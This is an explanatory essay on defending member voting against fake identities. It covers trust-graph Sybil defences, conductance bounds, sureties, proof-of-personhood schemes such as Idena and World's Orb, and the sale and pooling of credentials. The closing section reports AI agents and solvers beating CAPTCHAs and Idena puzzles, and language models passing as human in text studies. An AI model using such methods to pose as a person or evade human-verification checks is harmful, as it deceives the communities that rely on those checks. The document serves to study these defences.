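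In the software rounds of October 2025, the organisers combined this formula with a minimum donation of $1 and a Passport check. They also searched by hand for Sybils who had passed the check, but Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) reports that removing them would have made no practical difference. This is encouraging, although the organisers could only test the formula against the Sybils they found. The incentive to cheat was still strong, with about $8 in matching funds for every dollar donated. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports $36,657 in donations from 1,286 donors and $300,000 in matching funds.

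The new formula also penalises some genuine support. A co-founder of Recon, one of the projects, complained that Recon had ranked fifth by money donated and 13th by number of donors but 28th by matching funds. An organiser replied that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, had qualified for matching, and that four of those came from people who had given to no other project. Cluster matching gives such donors much less influence because someone who cares about only one project leaves the same record as a fake account created to support it.

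## Admitting members through a network of trust

A grant scheme can discount suspicious donors, but an association that gives each member one vote has to keep most fake identities off its register. It could admit only people whom existing members vouch for. But Douceur showed that attackers who hold enough accepted identities can vouch for any number of others, so counting vouches is not enough. The association can also use a *trust graph*, which has a point for each identity and a link between any two identities whose owners vouch for each other, to examine how an applicant's whole circle connects to the rest of the group.

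### Why fakes sit behind a bottleneck

Someone who invents 1,000 identities can easily link them to one another in any pattern, but they have to persuade an honest member to vouch for one of them to link it to that member. A link between an honest identity and a Sybil or its operator is called an *attack edge*, and SybilGuard depends on these edges being scarce.

SybilGuard, by Yu and colleagues, requires each pair of friends to agree on a secret key outside the system, for instance by telephone. If Alice trusts Malory, Malory can give their shared key to a thousand fake identities, but Alice's computer will treat every message that uses the key as coming over the same link. Honest users also limit themselves to a fixed number of friends, such as 30, so an attacker who takes over a popular account gains few attack edges.

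Many identities behind few links form a bottleneck, and *conductance* measures a graph's worst bottleneck. Take a set of identities *S*, count the links that leave it, and divide by the number of link ends its members hold, where each link has two ends. The conductance of the graph, Φ, is the lowest such ratio for any set that holds no more than half of all the link ends:

Φ = min (links leaving *S*)/(link ends in *S*).

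Suppose four honest members all vouch for one another, four fakes do the same, and one attack edge joins the two groups. The fakes have 12 link ends among themselves, and the attack edge adds one, for a total of 13. Only one link leaves the group, so the ratio of departing links to link ends is 1/13, or about 0.08. No other set has a lower ratio, so this is the graph's conductance. If each fake persuaded a different honest member to vouch for it, four links would leave a group with 16 link ends, and the conductance would rise to 0.25. The conductance of a large graph cannot go much above one half.

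The honest group in this example also has a ratio of 1/13, so a bottleneck shows that the graph has two parts, but not which part is fake. To tell them apart, a scheme has to start from someone who is already trusted. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites a related proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation measure that treats all members symmetrically can withstand Sybils, though some asymmetric ones can. In a group that votes, choosing the starting member is a political decision, because people close to that member will find it easiest to get in.

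### Random routes

SybilGuard lets one honest member, the verifier, decide whether to accept another identity, the suspect, without seeing the whole graph. It works as follows:

1. Each member draws up a random forwarding table once and keeps it. Whatever arrives from a given friend always goes on to the same next friend, and no two friends share an exit.
2. Each member sends a public key along routes of *w* steps, one starting with each friend. Everyone on a route forwards the key according to their table and records it, along with the number of steps it has travelled.
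3. When a suspect applies, the verifier looks for places where their routes cross. At each crossing, the verifier asks the member there whether the suspect's key is on record.
4. The verifier accepts the suspect if at least half of the verifier's own routes lead to a confirmed crossing.

Because the tables never change, two routes that use the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on. A fake's route can reach the honest part of the graph only through an attack edge, and all routes that enter through the same attack edge follow a single path, differing only in how many steps they have left. Members on that path record one key for each step number, so at most *w* fake keys can get through each attack edge. With *g* attack edges, a verifier whose routes stay among honest members accepts at most *g* × *w* fakes.

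The routes must still be long enough for those of two honest members to cross. Two routes in a group of *n* will probably cross if each includes about √*n* random stops, for the same reason that a shared birthday is likely in a room of 23 people. This requires the honest part of the graph to be *fast mixing*, meaning that someone who wanders from friend to friend ends up somewhere unrelated to the starting point after about log *n* steps. Bottlenecks slow mixing, so the graph must have high conductance. Since the random stops are about log *n* steps apart, the necessary route length grows as √*n* log *n*.

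In a simulated network of a million people, *w* was about 2,000, so 500 attack edges could let in as many fakes as there were honest members. *SybilLimit*, a successor by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues (2008), replaces the long routes with many short ones and compares only the last link of each. If the honest members have *m* links among themselves, everyone sends out about √*m* routes of about log *n* steps. An honest suspect needs about √*m* recorded endings to have a good chance of matching one of the verifier's. One attack edge lets the attacker record about √*m* × log *n* endings, enough for roughly log *n* fakes. The verifier also limits how many suspects each of its endings can admit, in case some of its own routes have ended up among the fakes.

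Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for SybilLimit that holds when the honest part of the graph is fast mixing and *g* is small compared with *n*/log *n*. With high probability, all but a small fraction of honest verifiers will accept nearly all honest members and O(log *n*) Sybils per attack edge (at most a fixed multiple of log *n*). They also prove that no protocol based on mixing time can reduce the number of Sybils per attack edge below a constant. The table compares the two protocols, and its last two rows use simulations with a million honest members.

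| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the limit on fakes per attack edge | √*n* log *n* | log *n* |
| Fakes accepted per attack edge | About 2,000 | About 10 |
| Attack edges needed for fakes to equal honest members | 500 | Nearly 100,000 |

A voting rule can be both safe and live only if there is fewer than one Sybil for every two genuine members. If ten Sybils get in per attack edge, a group with a million genuine members would reach that limit at 50,000 attack edges, or one for every 20 genuine members.

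Both protocols also give each verifier its own list of accepted members. Having separate lists hardly matters to someone choosing where to store copies of a file, but an election needs one register. An association could adopt the list of a single trusted member or admit anyone whom most verifiers accept. If it adopts one member's list, it risks choosing one of the few honest members for whom the guarantee fails, who are usually near attack edges.

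### What real networks look like

The guarantee requires few attack edges and no bottlenecks among the honest members. Yu and colleagues tested the second condition on two social networks, Friendster and LiveJournal, and on DBLP, a database that links computer scientists who have coauthored papers. Random walks in these networks mixed well within 10 to 20 steps, which the researchers presented as the first evidence that real social networks are fast mixing.

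In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) found that SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar schemes were in effect detecting the community around a trusted member. They worked out the order in which each scheme would accept identities. In an artificial network of two communities, each with 256 people, the four orders differed in detail, but all of them put the trusted member's community ahead of the other. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities identified fakes about as well as the schemes did. If an association has a branch in another town with few links to the main branch, these schemes may treat the whole branch as fake.

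Viswanath and colleagues then attached artificial fakes to eight real networks. They measured accuracy as the probability that a scheme would rank a random honest member above a random fake, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The schemes were less accurate on networks that divided more clearly into communities (correlation −0.81). On a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, accuracy fell well below 0.5 when the fakes' links were close to the trusted member, so the schemes were more likely to admit fakes than real students.

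*SoK*, a 2013 survey by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, estimates conductance at 0.016 for DBLP, 0.020 for Facebook users in New Orleans and 0.048 for a network of Wikipedia editors. To make such networks mix faster, SybilLimit's designers first removed everyone with fewer than five links, repeating this until everyone left had at least five. This removed over 85% of the 92,117 editors in the Wikipedia network. In an election, the removed editors would all lose their votes, although most associations have occasional participants like them.

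The strongest evidence about attack edges comes from Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. Volunteers checked 1,000 fake and 1,000 ordinary accounts by hand, and Yang, Wilson and colleagues used the differences between them to build a detector, described in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011). It flagged accounts that sent many friend requests, had few of them accepted, and had friends who were not friends with one another. Renren used it to ban about 100,000 accounts between August 2010 and February 2011. Together with the accounts that Renren had caught by other means since 2008, the researchers had 667,723 fakes to study.

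About 80% of these fakes had no link to any other fake. The rest formed 7,094 separate clusters, of which 98% had fewer than ten members. The table shows the five largest.

| Fakes in cluster | Links between fakes | Attack edges |
|---|---|---|
| 63,541 | 134,941 | 9,848,881 |
| 631 | 1,153 | 1,040,745 |
| 68 | 67 | 7,761 |
| 51 | 50 | 15,349 |
| 37 | 40 | 14,431 |

Every cluster had more attack edges (links between fake and real accounts) than links between its own fakes. The largest cluster had 73 times as many, an average of 155 attack edges per fake, so there was no bottleneck between the fakes and the real accounts. Most links between fakes were accidental, because operators used software that sent friend requests to popular accounts, some of which were other fakes, and fakes accepted almost every request.

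Alvisi and colleagues simulated this kind of attack on their Facebook network. The five methods they tested, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, scored between 0.34 and 0.49, all worse than random guessing.

The Renren data may overstate how isolated fakes are from one another. They include only detected fakes, and the new detector was more likely to flag accounts whose friends were not linked to one another. Alvisi and colleagues cite a study of another social network, Tuenti, that found large clusters of fakes behind few attack edges. Renren's fakes also existed mainly to advertise, so their operators needed links to real people to reach an audience. Most importantly, a link on Renren meant only that someone had accepted a friend request. Users accepted 26% of requests from fakes, compared with 79% from ordinary users, but they might have refused far more if accepting had meant vouching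 for a voter.

Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu (2016), in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, call attacks like the one on Renren *periphery attacks*. They replace the assumption that attack edges are few with the assumption that a random fraction of honest people will link to anyone, while the rest refuse every fake. Real people's friends tend to be similar in location, income, education or politics, so they often know one another. A Sybil that collects gullible friends from all over the network has many links, but few of those friends know one another.

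The method of Schoenebeck and colleagues certifies only people in the well-connected core of the network and aims to certify no Sybils. They consider it impossible to distinguish honest people on the periphery from Sybils using links alone. A website that recommends films can manage without those people's ratings, since it needs only a representative sample. But an association that used the method would take votes away from honest members because they knew too few of the others.

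Ford also objects that trust networks disadvantage people with few social connections, and that they threaten privacy. An association that publishes its trust graph so that members can check admissions also reveals who is friends with whom.

### Growing without a rising share of fakes

*Sybil-Resilient Conductance-Based Community Expansion* (Poupko, Shahaf and colleagues, 2019) adapts these ideas to a self-governing group that wants to grow. The method aims to keep the share of fakes below a set limit each time the group admits someone, without trying to identify them.

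In the paper's model, a genuine member is corrupt if they ever link to a Sybil, and honest otherwise. Sybils and corrupt members together are called *Byzantines*, a term from research on unreliable computers. The paper limits both, because a corrupt member may bring in more Sybils later. Honest members have no links to Sybils, so every attack edge joins an honest member to a corrupt one.

The condition for growth uses four quantities besides the conductance, Φ:

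- β is the highest share of Byzantines that the group will accept;
- *d* is the largest number of links that anyone has;
- α is the minimum number of links each member must have within the group, as a fraction of *d*;
- γ is the largest share of honest members' links within the group that may be attack edges.

Suppose a group of *n* members starts with a Byzantine share of no more than β, where β is at most 1/2 − 1/*n*. The share will stay within that limit if, after each admission, the enlarged group satisfies

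Φ > (γ/α) × (1 − β)/β.

The proof counts attack edges in two ways. If there are *H* honest members and *B* Byzantines, the honest members hold at most *dH* link ends, so there are at most γ*dH* attack edges. The Byzantines hold at least α*dB* link ends. Conductance cannot exceed the ratio of these two numbers, so Φ ≤ γ*H*/(α*B*), which rearranges to

*B*/*H* ≤ γ/(αΦ).

When the condition for growth holds, the right side is less than β/(1 − β), so the Byzantine share is below β.

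An online association, for example, has 80 honest members and 20 Byzantines, the most its 20% limit allows. Each member may have at most 20 links and must have at least 16 within the association, and at most 5% of honest members' links are attack edges. Then α is 0.8 and γ is 0.05, so the conductance must exceed (0.05/0.8) × (0.8/0.2) = 0.25.

Someone now applies to join, and the association can decide without determining whether this particular person is fake. If the applicant is a Sybil, admission would bring the number of Byzantines to 21, with at least 336 link ends. The 80 honest members have at most 1,600 link ends, so there are at most 80 attack edges. The conductance is then at most 80/336, or 0.24, and the association turns the applicant away. If the applicant is honest, the 81 honest members can have up to 81 attack edges, while the 20 Byzantines may have as few as 320 link ends.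 The ratio can then reach 81/320, just over 0.25, so the association can admit the applicant if the rest of the graph has no worse bottleneck.

The condition also sets a separate limit on Sybils, a share of β − γ(1 − β), or 16% in this example. Any Byzantines beyond that share must be real people, because honest members link to no Sybils and each corrupt member can hold only a limited number of links.

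The exact conductance of a large graph is computationally hard to find, but there are quick ways to estimate it. It is at least (1 − λ₂)/2, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes a random walk on the graph. When everyone has the same number of links, the condition on conductance is equivalent to one on the graph's *expansion*, the number of links leaving a set divided by the number of people in it.

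Poupko and colleagues show that a group can have high conductance without everybody knowing everybody else. In almost any random graph in which each person has 100 links, conductance is at least about 0.4, whatever the group's size. With α at 1, such a group could keep Byzantines below 20% even if 10% of honest members' links were attack edges. But people do not choose friends at random, and Alvisi and colleagues estimated conductances 8 to 25 times lower.

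The group can set α and estimate Φ, but it has no direct way to know γ. Poupko and colleagues suggest thorough checks on randomly chosen members and the people around them. These checks can find members who have already linked to a Sybil, but not those who will do so later, and the definition of corruption includes both.

The rule could also stop all admissions. Every member must have the minimum number of links, so if one falls below it, the test fails for every applicant. A Byzantine could drop below the minimum deliberately, and an honest member might fall below it because friends had withdrawn their links. Since the model includes no way to remove members, an association would need a separate procedure for such cases.

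### Sureties and fines

A trust graph is only as good as the promises behind its links. In *Foundation for Genuine Global Identities*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon define a *mutual surety* as a pair of pledges in which two people who know each other vouch for each other's identities. There are four types, and each one includes all the pledges before it:

| Type | What one person pledges about the other | Evidence |
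|---|---|---|
| 1 | They control the public key | They sign a new message with it |
| 2 | They declared it as their identity themselves | A signed and dated video of them doing so |
| 3 | It was the first identity they declared | Trust |
| 4 | They have declared no Sybils and never will | Trust |

The first two types of pledge can be checked quickly but do little to stop a person from holding several identities. The third is a pledge that an identity is genuine, and the fourth that its owner is honest. Shahaf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reasonably prove they have never declared another identity. The strongest pledges therefore depend on how well people know each other.

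The double fines in Gurin-Schleifer and colleagues' digital currency give members a reason to ask questions before they vouch for someone. If a Sybil's operator paid the whole fine, the Sybil would lose money on average once its chance of exposure rose above one half. If other people shared the fine, the chance of exposure would have to be higher to deter the operator.

Such a fine is harder to set in an association that votes. A Sybil in the currency has earned a known number of coins, but one whose vote helped sell the village hall may have earned its operator nothing that the association can measure. The hall may also belong to someone else by the time anyone exposes the Sybil. Members whom the operator deceived can be fined too. That risk should make members more careful about vouching and so reduce γ, but it also makes admission harder for newcomers with no close friends in the group.

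Rewards are another way to encourage exposure. *SybilLimit* mentions a proposal by Margolin and others to pay one Sybil for revealing other Sybils. The payment would have to be less than the cost of creating an identity, or people could profit by creating Sybils and reporting them.

### Adding faces to the graph

*De-SyRIS* (Ľaš, Homoliak and Mariani, 2026) combines a trust graph with facial recognition. In *Sybil-Resistant Identity Systems in Decentralized Environments*, Ľaš describes an earlier version with three stages.

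To register, a user scans their face in three dimensions with a phone. The encrypted scan goes to a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that keeps its data hidden even from the computer's owner. Software there checks that the scan is recent and shows a live person, then compares the face with those already registered. Because facial recognition can fail, a user it does not clear gets a restricted account until enough others endorse them.

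To form a link, two users meet in person and photograph each other. The software checks both photographs against the registered faces and records the link in a disguised form.

Finally, users show that they are well connected using *zero-knowledge proofs*, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. One user proves a link to a second, who extends the proof to a third, and so on, without anyone seeing the whole graph. Each user must show several paths that have no people in common. If 50 fakes can reach honest users only through their operator, none of them can show two such paths, because the operator would be on both.

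This answers part of Ford's objection about privacy. Ľaš contrasts the design with BrightID, whose public graph uses pseudonyms but can still reveal social ties. The design does not help people with few connections, who may struggle to find several separate paths, and Ľaš acknowledges that getting started is slow.

The face check also makes an attack like the one on Renren much harder, because each fake account needs someone to appear in person with a face that isn't already registered. The graph provides a second defence if an attacker registers artificial faces and forges photographs of meetings between them.

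Ľaš and colleagues built a working prototype and tested its functions in simulations with 1,000 entities on several kinds of social graph. Simulation can test whether the proofs work and whether the analysis suits a given pattern of links, but it can't measure how many real people would vouch for a stranger or how often a forged face would pass.

### Do purpose-built trust graphs avoid these problems?

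Much of the evidence against trust graphs comes from networks built for other purposes, such as socializing or co-authoring papers. Requiring members to meet in person and fining those who vouch for a fake should produce far fewer attack edges than Renren's friend requests did. However, a stricter standard of trust may also create more bottlenecks. Mohaisen, Hopper and Kim (2011), in *Keep your friends close*, found that networks built on close ties, such as co-authorship, mix more slowly than networks with looser ties, such as Facebook. They concluded that trust and fast mixing appear to be "at odds".

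In Poupko and colleagues' model, the number of Byzantines per honest member can be as high as γ/(αΦ), so if stricter vouching halves both the share of attack edges (γ) and the conductance (Φ), the group is no safer than before. With the conductance estimated for Facebook, 0.02, a group would have to keep attack edges below 1% of honest members' links to guarantee a Byzantine share of less than one-third. This assumes that everyone has the same number of links (α = 1), and the requirement is stricter if they don't.

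Poupko and colleagues also assume that honest people tend to avoid corrupt ones. This is plausible for cheats, but their definition of "corrupt" also covers anyone whom a Sybil has deceived, and people do not usually avoid their gullible friends. If a random tenth of members would vouch for a fake identity, about a tenth of everyone else's links would lead to those members. Keeping the Byzantine share below one-third would then require a conductance above 0.2, ten times the Facebook estimate.

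A group can meet these conditions if its members form a single dense community and rarely vouch for strangers. A village association may well meet them, but its secretary could probably spot a stranger without analyzing the trust graph. A national association with many local branches needs more help spotting strangers, but its graph will have bottlenecks between the branches.

Alvisi and colleagues suggest a more modest goal for such networks, in which each honest member identifies trustworthy people only within their own community. Branches could apply this by admitting their own members and combining the lists for national votes. But someone with real friends in two towns could join each town's branch under a different name, and neither group of friends would have reason to know about the other.

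## Proving that each voter is one person

A credential could expose someone who joins two branches of an association under different names. Its issuer might be making any of three claims about the holder:

- a human being is present;
- this human holds no other credential in the system;
- this human is a particular named person.

World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, separates the claims similarly. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), its app offers a "Proof of Presence" after a quick phone check and a "Proof of Human", meaning one unique person, after an iris scan. A "Proof of Attributes" uses government credentials to confirm details such as age or nationality, which is closest to the third claim, though it need not disclose a name.

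Voting requires proof that each voter is a different person. Proof that a human is present isn't enough, because one person at a keyboard can provide it forty times. A name is more than a vote count requires, and it doesn't prove that voters are different people either. Ford points out that a person with one documented history may also have another, and that criminals and spy agencies depend on this.

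A *proof of personhood* is a method for showing that an identity belongs to a real human who holds no other identity in the system. It does not determine who should have a vote, so if 41 people from the next village joined the hall association, all of them would pass the check.

### Four tests for a method

Ford judges proofs of personhood by four criteria:

- **Inclusion.** Any real person can take part, whatever their nationality, wealth, education or social connections, and without owning a phone. Someone who has lost every document, or even their memory, can start again.
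- **Equality.** Each person has one vote, and nobody can buy more. This rules out telephone numbers, internet addresses and credit cards as substitutes for people.
- **Security.** The method protects individuals from theft and the group from invented voters, even if any one official or device fails.
- **Privacy.** People can vote as they wish, free of surveillance, bribery and threats.

The criteria conflict, because a check thorough enough to find a second identity usually requires private information, or documents that some people lack. The table gives Ford's ratings of four kinds of method.

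| Method | Inclusion | Equality | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous events in person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biometrics | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| State identity documents | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Online checks by other members | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Ford rates what a well-designed version of each method could achieve, and concedes that it is unfair to measure other people's schemes against his own goals. He also helped invent the method that passes all four tests.

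### Gathering in person

Ford calls that method a *pseudonym party*. With a few hundred people, it works as follows:

1. Everyone gathers in an enclosed space before an announced time, when the organisers close the entrances.
2. People leave one at a time. Each shows a code containing a random number, and an organiser scans one code per person while a public display shows the running total.
3. The organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone can compare its length with the number of people they saw or filmed.
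4. Each code entitles its holder to vote until the next event, when it expires.

Participants don't give their names, and they may wear masks. Everyone has the same deadline, which makes the test simultaneous, as Douceur's results require. In many online schemes, by contrast, one person can pass the check this week and again next week under another name, with different witnesses.

The organisers are the weak point, because they could add codes to the list or invent a whole event and fake the film of it. Ford suggests a secret lottery that sends volunteers from other towns to attend and report. Corrupt organisers would then have to bribe nearly every stranger who turned up, since any of them might be a witness.

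A worldwide system also has to work across time zones, because noon in one place is three in the morning in another. Dividing the world into three regions with separate deadlines would help, but a few determined people near the borders could collect two tokens.

For most associations, the bigger problem is that people who can't attend, such as prisoners, carers and anyone on shift, lose their vote until the next event. Ford suggests that workers could register in advance and carry a tracking device to show that they attended no event elsewhere, which would include them but reduce their privacy. An association that already holds an annual meeting could issue tokens there at little extra cost, but this would exclude the members whom postal and email voting were meant to help.

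### Videos and puzzles

Proof of Humanity, a register kept on a blockchain, lets people enrol from home. According to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), an applicant submits a video of themselves with a deposit, and at least one registered member must vouch for them. For several days, any registered member can challenge the application. If an online court called Kleros agrees that the applicant has broken the rules, the challenger takes the deposit. Otherwise the applicant gets it back and joins the register.

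The deposit pays members to look for duplicates, but someone still has to notice that two videos show the same person. A register of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs of faces, and one of 10,000 contains almost 50 million. Software can compare them, but it will sometimes mistake two strangers for the same person. The procedure also doesn't stop one person from running several accounts that other people enrolled. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite evidence from a Kleros case in which one profile was accused of such "sock puppeteering".

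The video also creates a record linking a member's face to their account. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) describes a remedy in which registered members join a second, anonymous group. They can then prove that a message comes from someone in the group without revealing who sent it.

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, tests everyone at the same scheduled time every one to three weeks. Participants have two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle shows a set of pictures, chosen by another member, in two orders, only one of which tells a story. A new member needs an invitation, and their account gains a vote after passing two sessions. An account loses its status if its holder keeps missing or failing sessions. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, an unusually quick person may manage two accounts at once, or very rarely three.

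Idena also discourages people from selling their accounts. It locks a fifth of what each account earns. Anyone with the account's secret key can withdraw that money, which ends the account, so a buyer can't trust a seller who may have kept a copy of the key.

*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review that Berman co-wrote, counted 4,012 Idena identities and concluded that Idena provided a proof of personhood because no AI of the time could solve its puzzles.

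Other schemes assign members to check one another in small groups. In Encointer, for example, groups of about four meet at random places, all at the same time. Ford points out that these schemes must forgive some absences, and if an identity has to attend only half of its meetings, one hired person can keep two identities valid. Ford also notes that an attacker's identities will sometimes be assigned only to each other, and can then confirm a meeting that never took place. If the attacker holds 10% of identities, each one has about a 10% chance of being grouped only with the attacker's other identities in groups of two, but only 0.1% in groups of four. If identities earn money, the attacker can spend it on more identities, which raises the chance with every round.

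### Irises and identity documents

World enrols people with the Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs both irises. Software turns the image into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If none matches, the person receives a credential on their phone. According to Roberts (2026), in Fortune's *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, an app later uses the phone's camera to check the holder against the encrypted record from the Orb.

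Enrolment is much harder than unlocking a phone, because a phone compares its user with one stored pattern while a register compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Ford puts the false match rate for good iris recognition at about one in 100,000. At that rate, comparing one iris would falsely match a newcomer with 10,000 people in a register of a billion, or 180 in a register of 18 million, about the size of World's. If errors in the two eyes were independent, requiring both irises to match would reduce the 180 to about 0.002, or one false match for every 550 newcomers.

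India's Aadhaar system, which has enrolled more than a billion people, records two irises and ten fingerprints and treats a newcomer as a duplicate only if enough of them match an existing record. This protects honest people from false alarms, but a fraudster could stay below the limit by registering a second time with one real fingerprint and faking the rest, then use the real finger for everyday checks. A small group hardly has this problem, because in an association of 100, matching on even a single iris would wrongly flag only one honest applicant in a thousand.

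Ford objects to biometrics mainly because checking for duplicates requires a searchable record of everyone's bodies, and nobody can replace an iris after a leak. Roberts reports that World keeps no central database of individuals and encrypts the records so that the company can't read them. This limits what a thief could learn, but some part of the system must still be able to compare a new iris with all the earlier ones.

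InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026) reports that World had verified almost 18 million people by April 2026, less than 2% of the billion it had planned. It adds that some countries have temporarily banned the company's operations or opened investigations into them over privacy and security. In October 2026 World announced that Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital, were adopting its technology. Roberts writes that a badge on a Zoom call indicates that the caller is human and is the person they claim to be. These are the first and third claims, but a vote would use the second.

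The best-documented abuse of World's credentials is their sale. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese social media were offering credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, at one point allegedly for $30 each. At that price, the 41 extra votes needed to sell the village hall would cost $1,230. World says in its white paper that it expects determined attackers may fool or take over some Orbs. An attacker who controlled an Orb could enrol made-up irises, which would match nobody's.

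European states are building a different foundation. Under a regulation of 2024, every EU member state must provide residents with a free digital wallet containing their identity data, and that data must be unique within the state. But a person who shows the same data to several websites makes it possible to link their visits, and under rules that apply from 24 December 2026, any site that asks for the data must register. *Clear Human Web* therefore puts a single registered issuer between the wallet and the sites:

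1. The person's wallet shows the identity data to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs a limited number of tokens without seeing their contents, a technique called a *blind signature*.
3. The person spends one token at each site, which can check the signature but learns only that some person stands behind the visit.

This design limits each person to *k* identities per site in a given period, and *k* must be one for a vote. The limit depends on each person having only one pseudonym at the issuer, which wallets do not yet enforce. The legal guarantee of uniqueness also applies only within each state, so it does not by itself prevent someone from holding identity data from two states.

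Identity checks are subject to the faults of the documents they rely on. Ford notes that a fraudster may need to deceive or bribe only one official, and that refugees, stateless people and many homeless people have no suitable documents. A club whose members all live in one country with good records may accept these limits, but a worldwide online community that required documents would exclude people who have done nothing wrong.

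### One ballot without a name

A credential that proves uniqueness need not reveal its holder each time they vote. Suppose that each credential contains a secret number, *s*, and that each vote has a public label, *v*, such as "sale of the hall". The voter's software computes

tag = *F*(*s*, *v*),

where *F* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The voter sends the ballot with the tag and a zero-knowledge proof that the tag comes from some valid credential. If the same person votes again, the same *s* and *v* produce the same tag, and the association counts only one ballot. In the next vote *v* is different, so the tag is too, and nobody can link the two ballots. Ford describes tags of this kind for his tokens, and World uses a similar number for each setting in which someone presents its credential.

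The same technique would detect the person who joined two branches. If every branch used the label "membership of the national association", both applications would produce the same tag, although neither branch would learn the applicant's name from the tag.

Tags limit each enrolment to one vote, but someone who enrolled twice has two secrets and therefore two tags, so they can vote twice. Anonymity also makes mistakes harder to correct, because an association that discovers a fake credential after the vote may be unable to find the ballot cast with it.

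A group must also decide how long a pseudonym should last. If it changes at every vote, the group can't exclude a proven cheat from the next one. If it lasts a year, the group can refuse a cheat's pseudonym without knowing whose it is, but can also build a record of how each pseudonym's owner voted. In a small association, a year of votes might be enough to identify the owner.

An association that charges a subscription also has to know that each voter has paid. Before each vote, it can check payments against its register and blindly sign one token for each paid-up member. The secretary sees who collected a token but can't tell whose token a given ballot used.

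### Unique people under one operator

Idena offers the most detailed evidence of what happens after a system succeeds in counting people. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, no bots created fake Idena accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. But many accounts began sending their earnings to the same addresses at the same time, which suggested that someone else held their keys.

In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team that more than 500 people were taking the tests for pay. Modified versions of the software let paid test-takers solve puzzles without seeing their account's key. An account could earn between $2 and $14 for half an hour's work every one to three weeks. The study estimates median hourly incomes at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where another large operator worked, so an operator could pay local wages and keep the difference.

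Idena chose to let pools operate openly. From March 2021, accounts could delegate themselves to a pool, which cut its costs by running one computer for all of them. In return, the whole pool had only one vote. The network grew to a peak of 15,778 accounts in April 2022, mostly through large pools.

By 7 May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards. They made up less than 0.6% of the separate participants in the network. The three largest controlled about 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

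The evidence that operators controlled members' accounts comes from transaction patterns. All 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts showed signs that the operator had the members' keys, such as many accounts acting at the same instant and passing on all their earnings. These patterns can't show what the members understood, and some may have knowingly paid a trusted operator to manage their accounts.

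Ohlhaver and colleagues think this unlikely for most of them. They found no advertisements for such a service and no customer complaints. Two operators with about 14% of all accounts confirmed that they paid people to take the tests, and an Egyptian operator's video showed children taking part. The 40% may also be too low, since the study did not trace the transactions of 84 medium-sized pools with another 21.5% of accounts. Two of the study's three authors hold Idena's currency, and one of them founded the project, but the results are unfavorable to it.

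Each of these accounts could belong to a real person with no other account, so a perfect test of uniqueness would pass them all. Yet if each account had carried a vote, the 23 operators could have blocked any proposal that required more than 60% of the total. If a group treated their accounts as Sybils, the Sybil share would exceed the one-third limit for safety and liveness. Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that keeping out people who act like bots is the same problem as preventing collusion.

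Giving each pool a single vote protected Idena's decisions. Large pools, those with more than 15 accounts, held 61% of accounts but only 2.4% of votes. People outside the pools held about 27% of accounts and 89% of votes, which they used to change the system.

That defence worked because operators cared more about money than about votes. A pool could have released its accounts and recovered their votes after three rounds of tests, though the study records no case of this. An operator who wanted to win a vote would have no reason to declare a pool, and could hire 41 people at $2 each for $82.

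Ford's proposed dummy tokens would let hired voters defy their employer by keeping the real token. Each person at a gathering leaves their phone outside a curtained booth, where a machine prints the real token first and then several false ones. This protects people who have a preference but might vote against it out of fear or temptation. It does much less for someone who has never heard of the proposal being voted on and has no reason to keep the real token.

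### Generated faces, documents and puzzle answers

Adler and colleagues named these methods *personhood credentials* in a 2024 paper. A trusted issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. *Clear Human Web* describes the idea as a concept that has not yet been deployed. The 2024 paper's argument depended on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or break sound cryptography. AI therefore weakens a method most when its check takes place entirely on a screen.

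Puzzles have weakened more than other checks that a voter is human. By 2010, people were solving them for as little as a dollar per thousand. *Clear Human Web* reviews research in which one program now passes every challenge in a widely used version of reCAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs. In other research it reviews, tests of seven solving services and six AI agents found such defences broadly ineffective. Agents still fail some tests that require a realistic pattern of actions on a page, but a solver that adapts can catch up with a new defence within months.

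A program that can solve Idena's puzzles also defeats the rule that everyone must take the test at the same time. The two-minute limit makes it hard for one person to take the test for two accounts, but a thousand copies of a program can run at once. In August 2022, Idena added visual noise to its pictures to make them harder for AI, but solvers have learned to overcome this kind of defence elsewhere.

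In video checks, software that looks for duplicates may catch a cheat who films their own face twice, but it would pass every generated face, because a generated face matches nothing on the register. The scheme then depends on the people who vouch for applicants and on whether anyone can recognise a fake. In experiments cited by *Clear Human Web*, 4,600 participants could not detect personal profiles written by a language model, and judges in another study who compared a model with a real person took the model for the human 73% of the time. Both experiments used text, so they are only indirect evidence about video, though Ford expected in 2020 that generated talking heads would soon be as convincing as real participants.

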